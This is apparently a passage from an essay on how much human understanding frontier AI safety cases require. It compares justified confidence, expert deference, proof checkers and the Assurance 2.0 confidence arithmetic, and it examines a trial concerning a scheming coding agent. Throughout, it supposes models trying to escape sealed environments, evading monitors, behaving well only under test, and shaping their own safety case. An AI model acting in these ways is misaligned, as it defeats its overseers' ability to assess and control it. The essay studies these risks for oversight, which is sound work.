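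The comparison has two problems, though. Before people in the third group could insert any code, they had to explain how it handled state updates, meaning changes to the information that the program keeps. The bug was a faulty state update, so they had in effect practised for it and might have done worse on a bug elsewhere in the program. The group without AI had finished only 42% of the requirements, so they probably had less code to search. Explaining a safety case may likewise prepare people mainly for the questions that someone thought to ask.

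Sankaranarayanan calculates the debt by subtracting the percentage of people who repaired the bug from the application's average score. This gives 69.3 points for unrestricted AI and 27.6 with explanations. The two quantities measure different things, so the figures in the table are more informative.

Bloomfield acknowledges that this evidence comes from programming. The participants were novices with an average age of 22 who worked for two hours, and Sankaranarayanan accepts that experts might gain nothing from having to explain routine code. Sankaranarayanan also cites some evidence about professionals. In an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, and those with AI help scored 17% lower on a skills test afterwards. But an assessor judges a system and usually doesn't have to repair it. The closest parallel to the programmers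 in these studies is probably an engineer at the developer who let an AI system write the grading code and must now work out, under pressure, why its count has changed.

### The premise that opponents deny

Bloomfield's view comes down to a short argument:

1. A person can't responsibly allow a dangerous system to go ahead without a grasp of its risk.
2. Only understanding the safety case gives a person that grasp.
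3. So the person who allows the system to go ahead must understand the safety case.

Opponents deny the second premise. Maya's mother had an excellent reason to believe the food laboratory, though she couldn't follow its mass spectrometry. She therefore grasped the risk, if grasping a risk means having good reason to believe it is low.

Bloomfield means more than this by "grasp". Following Elgin, he means the ability to explain, predict and work out what follows when something changes. The second premise is then hard to deny, because that ability is more or less what understanding is. Opponents would instead reject the first premise and ask why a responsible decision needs more than a good reason to believe the risk is low.

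His best answer is that circumstances change. Suppose the laboratory took its sample at noon and someone cut the cake with the sandwich knife at one o'clock. If the mother knows only the laboratory's result, she can't tell whether it still applies. Bloomfield proposes that decision-makers write a Personal Understanding Statement, which records what they understand and why it is enough for the decision. The mother's could be very short, because she only needs to know when the laboratory took its sample and what has touched the cake since. She can know both without following the mass spectrometry.

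## The view that justified confidence is enough

Most people would think Maya's mother sensible to trust the food laboratory. People who side with her against Bloomfield say that a decision-maker needs only justified confidence, a degree of belief backed by good reasons, whether or not the decision-maker can follow the evidence. Some engineers define assurance similarly. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) writes that only an omniscient person could know that claims about a system are true. Everyone else can at most have confidence in them, which must rest on reasons to be rational. This leaves open whether the decision-maker must understand those reasons or can rely on someone else who does.

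### Reliable processes

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly yields true beliefs, such as eyesight in good light but not wishful thinking. People can have justified beliefs about what they see without knowing how their eyes work, and Goldman didn't assume that someone with a justified belief could state the justification. On this theory, called reliabilism, the mother is justified because the laboratory usually gets the answer right and she believes what it tells her.

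Goldman added a condition about defeaters, under which a belief isn't justified if the person could have used another reliable process that would have changed their mind, such as remembering something they already knew. If the mother had noticed a peanut butter sandwich beside the cake and forgotten about it, the laboratory's record wouldn't be enough to justify her belief. Likewise, a manager who has heard an engineer complain that the grading code skips some files can't rely on its count alone. But Goldman didn't extend the condition to gathering new evidence, so leaving 200,000 transcripts unread doesn't automatically make the manager's belief unjustified.

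Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the story of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think so. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, but BonJour thought the belief irrational. A manager who approved a training run because of a process that happened to be reliable, without evidence that it was, would be in Norman's position. Anyone who applies reliabilism to safety should therefore ask for evidence, like the mother's, that the process is reliable.

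That evidence is hard to get because every process belongs to many types, each with its own success rate. The laboratory's test of the cake is a food test, a peanut test and a test run by a tired technician. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman used this "generality problem" to argue against reliabilism in 1998. For an established laboratory, the rates are probably all high, so it hardly matters which one we use. But the developer's grading code might have an excellent record on last year's model and no record on this one, and reliabilism doesn't settle which record counts.

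### Trust in experts

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) starts from a physics paper with 99 authors, who had measured how long certain subatomic particles last. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many wouldn't have known how their colleagues got a given number. If knowing a result required having all the evidence for it, none of the 99 would have known the result they published. Hardwig concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself", because a person can have good reason to believe something by having good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it.

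On this view, deferring to experts leads to better beliefs as well as saving time. A layperson who insisted on personally judging the particle measurements would end up with worse beliefs than one who deferred. The same may be true of a senior manager who overrules a security team after skimming its transcripts.

In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that deferring to an expert is reasonable only if the expert is competent, honest, careful and aware of the limits of their own knowledge, so trust in a result depends partly on trust in somebody's character. This is a problem if an AI system wrote the evidence. The developer can test whether the system grades transcripts accurately. But whether it would report a finding that counted against itself is close to the question the safety case is supposed to answer, so an argument that relied on the system's honesty would nearly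 assume its conclusion.

### Opaque computers and unexplained medicines

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek carried reliabilism over to computers in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They were writing about scientific simulations, which take so many steps that no human could examine all the relevant ones. On their view, called computational reliabilism, researchers can still be justified in believing the results, and the grounds come from four sources. For the developer's grading code, these might be:

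- **Verification and validation:** the code gives the right answer on transcripts whose answers people already know.
- **Robustness:** the count stays much the same when engineers change details that shouldn't matter.
- **History:** similar code has succeeded or failed in the past.
- **Expert knowledge:** people who understand such tests designed the code and judge its results.

People can collect these grounds without reading 200,000 transcripts, but someone still has to know which details shouldn't matter. Computational reliabilism therefore reduces the understanding required but doesn't eliminate it.

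Alex John London points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they still don't know for certain why lithium steadies people's moods. They were right to use both, because experience and trials showed that the drugs helped. London thinks doctors should judge AI systems the same way, by carefully testing how accurately they perform a specific task, and that requiring explanations could deprive patients of the more accurate system.

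He also distrusts explanations because medicine has had so many bad ones. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested one of them. Heart attack survivors with extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors could clearly explain why the drugs should save lives. In the trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. A doctor who could explain the mechanism would have made worse decisions than one who knew only these results.

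This is a serious problem for anyone who treats understanding as the test of a safety case. But the trial worked because the researchers could count deaths, and because a pill has the same effect inside or outside a trial. A frontier AI developer can't count catastrophes in a comparison group, and its model may be able to detect when someone is testing it.

### Proofs too long to read

Mathematicians have spent fifty years deciding what to do about proofs that nobody can read. Mathematics has more reason than any other field to insist that people follow the argument, because its results rest on argument alone.

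The four colour theorem says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that any counterexample would have to contain one of fewer than 2,000 arrangements of regions, then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that none of these could appear in a smallest counterexample. People could follow the strategy but could not check the computer's work by hand.

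In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko objected that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, unlike a traditional proof, wasn't surveyable. He imagined a community of Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon so much that they begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. To Tymoczko, an appeal to a computer has the same form. Unlike the Martians, people have grounds for their trust, but those grounds come from engineering and physics. He concluded that mathematicians who accept the theorem have let something like an experiment into mathematics, though he didn't claim the theorem was doubtful.

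A safety engineer might not mind this, since safety cases depend on experiments anyway. Three computer scientists, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, made a more damaging criticism for safety in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof because colleagues read it, explain it to one another, find a shorter version and use the theorem elsewhere, and an important mistake is likely to surface along the way. Proofs that a program is correct are too long and dull for anyone to treat this way. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". They thought the programmer would have little reason to feel reassured.

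Peer review could not fully verify Thomas Hales's proof of Kepler's conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. The proof, which Hales announced in 1998, consisted of about 300 pages of text and a large body of computer code. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain it was correct but were too exhausted to certify it. The journal published the paper in 2005. By then Hales had started a project to write out the entire proof in a form that a computer could check, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014.

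By then Georges Gonthier had done the same for the four colour theorem. In both cases the computer check confirmed what most experts already believed, which is mild evidence that their confidence was justified. Computer checking also answers part of the 1979 argument, because it verified a proof that twelve experts had given up checking after years of work, when they were 99% certain.

### How a proof checker works

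A trusted checker is a small program that accepts an output only if it comes with a valid proof or certificate, so nobody needs to trust the program that made the output. The largest famous example concerns Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether someone could colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Their program found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof of impossibility took up 200 terabytes. A person reading 25 characters a second without sleeping would need about 250,000 years to read it.

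The individual steps are easy. One could be the statement that 3 and 4 can't both be red while 12 and 13 are both blue. To check it, the checker supposes that they are:

1. The triple 3, 4, 5 can't be all red, so 5 must be blue.
2. The triple 5, 12, 13 can't be all blue, so 5 must be red.
3. The number 5 can't be both, so the supposition is impossible and the statement holds.

The checker adds the statement to its list of established facts and moves on to the next, which may use it. If the last step derives a contradiction without supposing anything, no colouring exists. The program that found the proof used elaborate guesswork to decide which steps to try, but where a step came from makes no difference to the check. An error in the guesswork leads to a rejected proof or to no proof.

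Lean, a programming language for mathematics, works on the same principle with a richer set of rules. A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows. An author who hasn't proved a step can mark the gap with the word "sorry". When OpenAI released solutions to ten old problems in August 2026, Quartz (2026) noted that the Lean files contained no "sorry", so no step was left out.

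If the checker is sound, the statement in the file follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, but it may still be the wrong statement. If Heule and his colleagues had typed 4, 5, 6 into their list of triples by mistake, the checker could have approved a valid proof about the wrong list. Luís Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later removed this risk by also formally verifying the translation from the mathematical problem into the checker's input. People then only had to read a short formal statement of the problem and agree that it was the right one. That is far less to read than 200 terabytes, but people still have to do it themselves, because the checker has no access to what they meant.

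It doesn't check originality either. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results in OpenAI's August release used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

This limitation affects safety claims more than theorems. The developer could prove that its network filter blocks every message except those to one internal server, and a checker could confirm the proof, but the model might still get out through a shared folder. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who argues that mathematics can at most show that a program meets its formal specification, and that whether the specification "actually does something useful" isn't a mathematical question.

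### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in theoretical computer science.

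OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day and revised another fourteen. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two depended on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Lean's kernel should reject a proof that contains this kind of sign error.

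The best confirmation so far comes mostly from Lean. By late November, Infobae put the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42%. If each family has one main result, Lean had accepted roughly 156, and people still had to check the other 216. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. International Business Times reported in October that mathematicians hadn't confirmed the famous claims and that such reviews often take months or years.

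People are unlikely to catch up soon. *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and said only seven seemed relevant and only one had a formal verification. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

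Townsend's suggestion is close to what a defender of justified confidence would recommend. A mathematician can believe a Lean-checked theorem without trusting the model or following the proof, provided the formal statement is right. For results not checked in Lean, the only general ground for confidence is the model's record, especially how often its claimed proofs are wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. That would make the record more complete, but the rate of false proofs is more useful because an acknowledged failure doesn't mislead anyone.

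De Millo and his colleagues would point to a different case, described by the mathematician Melissa Lee. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), a senior colleague of hers tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unclear that he would have rejected it as a referee. Even if that theorem is true, he can't do much with the proof. Mathematicians want new methods as well as answers, so this matters more to them than to a manager who only wants to know whether a filter works, at least until the filter has to change.

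### How Assurance 2.0 calculates confidence

A safety case has no kernel, because most of its claims are about the world. Readers might still want to know how much confidence it deserves. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed a way to calculate this as part of Assurance 2.0, but they treat the number as the least important part of the assessment.

An assessor first checks the logic, making sure that each claim follows from those beneath it, with no gap that could hide a danger. Conditions that a step depends on, such as "we have identified every hazard", go into a separate side-claim so that readers will notice them. The assessor also looks for defeaters and examines any doubts that remain. Bloomfield and Rushby want the argument to be indefeasible, meaning that people have considered the objections thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

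They then separate the measured claim, such as "the grading code flagged 12 of 200,000 runs", from the useful claim it is meant to support, such as "the model does not try to escape". Confidence in the useful claim is the probability that it is true given the measured one. Before estimating it, assessors should ask how surprising the evidence would be if the useful claim were false. Suppose the chance of a low count is 99% if the model never tries to escape, and 90% if it does try but behaves well in tests. The count then favours the first possibility by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, and another 200,000 transcripts of the same kind would hardly help.

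Above the evidence, the calculation depends on why a claim has several others beneath it. In their original method, Bloomfield and Rushby multiplied the confidences or added up the doubts, where doubt is 100% minus confidence. In August 2025 they stopped recommending this for general use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, replaced it with different rules for different kinds of support. Here is what the rules give for two supporting claims, one with 95% confidence and the other with 90%:

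| How the two claims support the one above | Rule | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| They test the same thing by independent methods | Multiply the doubts | 99.5% |
| The first covers everything the second does | Take the higher | 95% |
| Each covers a different half of the risk | Take the weighted average | 92.5% |
| Both must hold for the claim above to hold | Add the doubts | At least 85% |

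The doubt in the last row is thirty times that in the first, although both rest on the same evidence. Each result must also be multiplied by confidence in the side-claim. If an assessor is only 90% sure that the two methods are independent, the 99.5% falls to 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from the better method alone.

Such numbers can help people who would otherwise misunderstand one another. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which officials interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently. They also mention the Challenger disaster, in which engineers were seriously worried about the space shuttle's seals in the cold, while managers relied on risk figures that were far too optimistic.

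Confidence doesn't have to be extreme to be useful, because it can be combined with testing. Rushby calculates the chance that a system fails on a given demand by multiplying the chance that it contains a fault by the chance that a faulty system fails. Suppose a nuclear protection system may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. If the regulator assumes that the system is faulty, tests have to show that it meets that limit. If good engineering has made the regulator 90% confident that there is no fault, tests only have to show that a faulty system would fail at most once in 100 demands, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

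### Four hundred claims

Suppose that all 400 claims in the developer's case have to be true for its conclusion to hold, and that the assessors have 99.9% confidence in each. The 0.1% doubts in the 400 claims add up to 40%, so the case guarantees only 60% confidence that every claim is true. If the claims are independent, the figure is 0.999^400, or about 67%. It could be as high as 99.9% if the claims all tend to be true or false together, but the developer would have to show that they do. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also warns that small doubts in a large argument can add up to a significant one, and reports that practitioners doubt whether qualitative evidence can be reduced to a single number.

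To guarantee 99% confidence, the doubts must add up to no more than 1%, which allows an average of 0.0025% per claim, or 1 in 40,000.

A developer can improve the result in two ways without learning anything new about the model. The bad way is to delete claims. Removing 200 of the 400 would raise the guarantee from 60% to 80%, although the case would be missing half its argument. This is one reason Bloomfield and Rushby gave up their original formulas as a general method and insist on checking the logic first.

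It is better to reorganise the defences. If the claims describe two separate barriers, with 200 claims each, and either barrier is enough to prevent escape, the doubt in each is at most 20%. If the barriers are independent, the combined doubt is at most 4% and confidence rises to 96%. With 90% confidence in their independence, it falls to about 86%. An assessor might then contribute most by looking for something that would breach both barriers at once, such as a shared password, since reading a few thousand more transcripts would help much less.

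One possible source for a figure like 1 in 40,000 is expert judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their confidence figures are subjective, and preferably agreed on by assessors together. An expert can probably tell a 90% claim from a 99% one, but to support a doubt of 1 in 40,000 from the expert's record alone, at the usual 95% level of statistical confidence, would take about 120,000 similar claims with none of them false. That is 300 safety cases of this size without a mistake, and nobody has written 300 safety cases for frontier AI.

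Machine-checked proofs could bring the doubt that low for some claims, such as the network filter claim. But if 100 of the 400 claims had perfect proofs, the 1% would still be divided among the other 300, and the target for each would move only from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 30,000. Those 300 would include the claims about what the model tries to do, for which nobody has a formal specification.

The remaining possibility is to give up on absolute figures. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that the absolute values from their earlier calculations "carry little significance" and were for comparing arguments, or parts of one argument. They also cite a study in which Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway tested 12 other methods for calculating confidence by altering the original authors' examples, and got implausible results from every method. Bloomfield and Rushby say their new method avoids those failures.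 Even so, a manager who learns that the escape argument is weaker than the security argument can decide where to send the engineers but still doesn't know whether to approve the run.

These problems weaken the view that justified confidence is enough less than they weaken the arithmetic. Maya's mother never calculated anything, and the laboratory's record was still a good reason. The arithmetic does show how much of the support for a large safety case has to come from reasons other than its length. For Bloomfield and Rushby, the main one is "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, what its hazards are and how its developers have dealt with them, which they describe as the essence of justified confidence. If they are right, the manager's confidence depends on somebody's understanding, though not necessarily the manager's own.

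## The view that partial understanding with stated trust is enough

A manager who relies on someone else's understanding ought to know whose it is, which part of the case it covers and why it deserves trust. Maya's mother could say all of this about the food laboratory.

People who hold this middle view accept that nobody grasps every part of a large safety case. They ask decision-makers to show where their own understanding stops and to justify each thing they take on trust beyond that point. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, turned this idea into a procedure. Bloomfield had sketched the procedure's two main documents a few months earlier, so the middle view is partly a development of his own position.

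### The two documents

Domain experts write the first document, the Understanding Basis. It contains a safety case in Assurance 2.0 form and reasons to think that the understanding in it is good enough for one particular decision. The experts must show that the argument is coherent, that evidence connects it to the real system, that its simplifications are true enough for the decision, and that it either agrees with outside sources or explains why it doesn't. Most of these requirements come from Elgin's account of understanding.

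The experts also check whether the case seems coherent only because something was left out. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether someone drew the system's boundary too narrowly or played down an expert's disagreement. In the developer's case, such questions might lead someone to the 40 runs in which agents left notes for one another and the grading code recorded "untidy output".

The decision-maker writes the second document, the Personal Understanding Statement. It works like a small safety case about the decision-maker, and its top claim is that their understanding is sufficient for this decision. Below that are four claims, one for each thing they have to understand. For the manager in the invented example, these are:

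- the safety justification, meaning the 400 claims and the evidence for them
- the system in its context, which includes the sealed environment and the people who can halt the run as well as the model
- the decision, including what would follow if it turned out to be wrong
- the framing of the decision, or why the manager is choosing between continuing and stopping when a third option might be to continue for a week and look again.

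The framing matters most, because a manager could understand everything else perfectly and still be answering the wrong question.

For each of the four, the decision-maker should have five abilities. Here is what they might involve for the claim that the model does not try to escape:

| Ability | What the manager could do |
|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the claim depends on the count of flagged runs |
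| Explain | Describe the argument to a colleague in their own words |
| Predict | Say which claims would weaken if an engineer opened a network connection |
| Challenge | Think of an escape route that the tests may have missed |
| Revise | Say what further evidence would justify approval, and whether the team could get it |

The manager doesn't need to do all of this alone. Wherever they claim to understand part of the case, they state whether they have direct grasp of it or are relying on warranted deference. Direct grasp means they can reconstruct and defend that part themselves. Warranted deference means they can't reconstruct it but state their grounds for trusting those who can.

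Deference still requires some understanding. A manager who defers to the network team about the filter must know what the filter contributes to the argument and what would happen if it failed. Knowing only that the network team is satisfied is not enough.

### The register of what is not understood

The Personal Understanding Statement also includes a register of gaps. For each gap, the decision-maker records how well they grasp it ("not at all", "its role only", "partially" or "fully") and whether their decision depends on it. If the decision doesn't depend on the gap, recording it is enough. If it does, they must close the gap, have good reason to defer to someone else, or not make the decision.

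The manager's register might contain these five rows:

| Part of the case | Do I grasp it? | Does my decision depend on it? | What I will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the computers share out the training calculations | Its role only | No | Record the gap and move on |
| Why the network filter blocks outside messages | Its role only | Yes | Defer to the network team, because a proof checker accepted their proof and a second team failed to get past the filter |
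| Whether the tests cover the shared folder | Partially | Yes | Spend an afternoon with the engineer who designed the tests, then reassess |
| When the operators must halt the run | Fully | Yes | Nothing more, since I have explained it to a colleague without notes |
| How the grading code recognises an escape attempt | Not at all | Yes | Do not approve the run |

The last gap stops the decision because the manager has nobody to defer to. An AI system wrote the grading code, and no one knows its rules for flagging a run. The engineers may have other grounds for trusting the code, such as its results on transcripts whose correct grades they already know, but they would have to produce that evidence.

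The manager could also postpone the decision on the training run and pay two engineers to study the flagging rules for a fortnight first. The manager can approve that work without understanding the rules.

The second question's weakness is that it asks people to judge the importance of something they don't understand. In the trial by Barrett and colleagues, one participant wrote that only the results of an AI model's internal architecture mattered to the decision, and added "IIUC" ("if I understand correctly"). People can sometimes make this judgement if they know a component's role, but not if they understand it "not at all", so someone else should check any row that combines "not at all" with "no".

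### Tests of understanding

Barrett and colleagues don't want to rely on what decision-makers write about themselves, so they designed tests that make passive agreement difficult, a technique they call designed friction. One participant proposed these, among others, for checking whether someone understands a system and its context:

- Explain the system to a colleague without notes, then answer questions for 15 minutes. To pass, the decision-maker must never fall back on "the case says so", and the colleague must be able to restate the hazards and controls afterwards.
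- Predict the effects of six changes that an expert has kept secret, such as halving the time that overseers have available. At least five predictions must be correct or well reasoned.
- Spend 90 minutes without AI help applying prompts such as "assumed" and "deferred" to each part of the description. The decision-maker must find at least two credible defeaters that nobody has recorded.
- Find every error that an expert has planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are.

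The proposed tests of the decision and its framing are less strict. Many require a short written answer, which the decision-maker or the project group then evaluates. For example, one test has the decision-maker estimate what a delay would cost, although according to the proposal neither they nor the group can accurately check the answer. A confident manager could pass several of these tests without learning anything.

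Nobody has taken any of the tests. Barrett and colleagues say they devised them but did not try them out, so we don't know whether the tests are practical or measure understanding. The pass marks are therefore guesses. Even if people could pass, someone would still have to find out whether those who pass make better decisions.

### The RobotCorp trial

The first of the two trials concerned RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. The company wants an AI coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The team focused on scheming, which here means that the agent secretly pursues a goal the company doesn't share.

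Four people ran the trial over 12 weeks, with help from a team leader and Bloomfield. Arcadia Impact, which organised the programme, had advertised it as unpaid work for eight hours a week. At that rate, the four had 384 hours in total, a little under a quarter of a person-year.

They hoped to reuse a safety case in which Google DeepMind had argued that the model lacked the ability to scheme successfully. It didn't transfer well because it covered use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. Reviewers had also taken "severe harm" in that case to mean more than $1 billion, 100 times RobotCorp's limit of $10 million.

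So the team restricted the agent to product developers and added controls, such as physical limits on the robots that no software can override, and code reviewers who don't see the agent's explanation of a change until they have formed their own view. Eventually they also changed the decision under consideration, from whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent to whether it should pay to develop these controls and gather evidence about them.

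Barrett and colleagues consider this their main finding. The attempt to show sufficient understanding led them to improve the design, when they might have expected only to document it. Two of their checks were especially productive:

- They examined four simplifications inherited from Google DeepMind's case, such as the idea that an AI system's stealth is equivalent to a human's. None was true enough to keep. Three became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the fourth.
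- They compared their case with official UK guidance on employees who betray their employers. This revealed risks they had overlooked, including that the agent might manipulate staff or help an outsider get into the company's systems.

The result is still far from a finished safety case. The team hasn't gathered evidence for the new controls or calculated confidence in the conclusion, and it doesn't claim the agent is safe to deploy. Replacing a hard decision with an easier one is reasonable if RobotCorp returns to the hard one later. But one participant worried that the company might face an endless series of similar decisions if nobody can ever evaluate the agent properly.

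The trial also provides little evidence about whether one person could understand the whole, because each of the four participants wrote about only one of the four things a decision-maker has to understand. Writing the statements did make them admit gaps, even though they had worked on the Understanding Basis themselves.

### A decision about superintelligence

In the second trial, the team applied the procedure to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that building artificial superintelligence with current techniques would lead to human extinction, and proposes a treaty to prevent it. The decision-makers would be heads of government, and the system they would have to understand doesn't exist yet.

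The team could still divide the argument into claims, for example that such a system is achievable and that it would overpower human oversight. They could also ask which simplifications the argument relied on. But they only sketched an Understanding Basis and ran out of time to write a Personal Understanding Statement, so this trial didn't test the part of the method that concerns the decision-maker.

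It did show that deference has a limit. People usually justify trusting experts by citing their competence in the field, and Barrett and colleagues note that this is harder when nobody has experience of the system. The problem also affects more ordinary decisions. One of RobotCorp's proposed controls would look for harmful code that the agent had assembled gradually over several changes. The team found no standard precedent for this control and concluded that deference couldn't settle doubts about how well it works.

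### Keeping the top level readable

The manager needs an overview short enough to read before deciding what to take on trust. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) recommends dividing large cases into modules. For instance, the argument that engineers have found every hazard can go in its own module, and the main argument then cites only that module's conclusion. The guidance also advises arguing compliance with standards separately, because authors who mix it with the arguments about risk and confidence tend to ramble.

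Safety arguments are also easier to understand when they leave out unnecessary details of the system. *Principled Safety Assurance Arguments* (Annable, Lawford and colleagues, 2026) identifies the tendency to include such details as one of the main obstacles to understandable arguments.

One way to choose the modules comes from computer science, where engineers give each component a contract stating what it guarantees and what it assumes. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) applies this to safety cases. The network filter's contract might guarantee that no message leaves except to one internal server, on the assumption that nobody changes the settings during the run. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) assigns one module to each guarantee and another to each "refinement", the step where engineers show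 that the guarantees of the parts together imply the guarantee for the whole.

Suppose the developer divides its 400 claims into 16 modules of 25. The manager reads each module's guarantee and list of assumptions. At 15 minutes per item, this takes 8 hours, compared with 100 hours for all 400 claims. But 16 modules form 120 pairs, and one module in any pair might undermine the other. Checking each pair for 15 minutes takes another 30 hours. Modules therefore save 62 hours rather than 92, although someone other than the manager can check the pairs.

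These checks matter because a summary can omit a dependence between modules. Suppose one module contains the argument that the sealed environment would contain an escape attempt, and another the argument that the monitoring team would stop it. The assessors have 5% doubt about each. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But suppose both rely on the same logging software, and a fault in it accounts for 4 of the 5 percentage points in each module. The chance that both fail is then about 4%, sixteen times as high. A summary that gives only the two guarantees and their 5% doubts would be the same in both cases.

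RobotCorp's case contained such dependencies. The claims that the agent lacked stealth and situational awareness rested on the same evaluation method, so a flaw in the method could affect both. The company also planned to check the agent's code with several tools, in the hope that they wouldn't all miss the same errors. But if the agent had helped write those tools, they might share its blind spots. The code review argument alone couldn't reveal this problem, which the team addressed in a separate part of the case.

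SCSC advises authors to record shared assumptions and dependencies at the boundaries between modules. The logging software should therefore appear in the assumptions of both modules, where the manager or a simple search could find it. Authors can safely leave much of the evidence out of the top level, as long as the assumptions and dependencies that modules share remain visible.

### Chains of deference

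People who think that decision-makers must understand the case will worry about where the deference ends. A chief executive may defer to the chief technology officer, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues raise this example themselves but do not say what would justify such a chain. If each of the three people who defer has an independent 90% chance of being right that the next person understands, the chance that all three are right is only about 73%.

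The engineers whom others ultimately trust may not understand the case either. In the trial, one participant wrote that the decision depended on the team's main safety target, a chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months, but that they did not understand at all how the team had arrived at it. Deferring to a colleague wouldn't have helped, because the case contained no derivation of the number.

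A defender could reply that the register worked, since it exposed a gap that an ordinary signature would have hidden. The chief executive could also shorten the chain by questioning the engineers directly and asking the engineers to take the same tests. In one of the proposed tests, decision-makers say what they would do if they learned that the technical team they trusted hadn't understood a risk either. This seems a good reply as long as someone follows each chain to its end. If everyone only records their trust in the next person, the company will have documented the chain well, but no one will understand the grading code.

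### More paperwork

Those who think justified confidence is enough make the opposite objection, that the method asks for too much. Maya's mother trusted the laboratory without having to pass an exam, and the time a manager spends writing about their own understanding might be better spent by engineers testing the barriers. Bloomfield himself warned about persuasive paperwork, but his method adds two documents when there is already too much of it. An AI system could also easily write a convincing Personal Understanding Statement that admits a few modest gaps.

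Barrett and colleagues describe the extra analysis as modest and point to the defeaters it uncovered. They also argue that tests of understanding offer some protection if an AI agent influences its own safety case, because a document designed to win approval won't help a manager who has to defend it unaided. This is a good argument for live tests, but it hardly applies to written answers that managers mark themselves.

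The evidence that the method improves safety is weak. Several of the defeaters came from an earlier review of Google DeepMind's case or from an ordinary brainstorming session, and the people who judged the method a success had helped to develop it. They also had no comparison group. Four other people might have found just as many problems by spending the same 384 hours on a conventional review.

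## How much of frontier AI development people can still review

The developer in the invented example has only 200,000 transcripts to read. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses software to go through roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts of its AI agents' work every week. The software passes about 50 of them to a person.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged (added to the shared code it runs) in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counted the lines in production that it could trace to Claude. Other software wrote some of the remaining lines, so people typed less than 20%. Counting lines doesn't measure their importance. For example, the rule for recognising an escape attempt might take up ten of the 500,000 lines in the developer's grading code.

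The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more code isn't necessarily more useful. But reviewers have to read code whether or not it is useful, so the increase is a reasonable guide to their workload. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and a Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before engineers can merge them. One employee described what amounts to epistemic debt, saying that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

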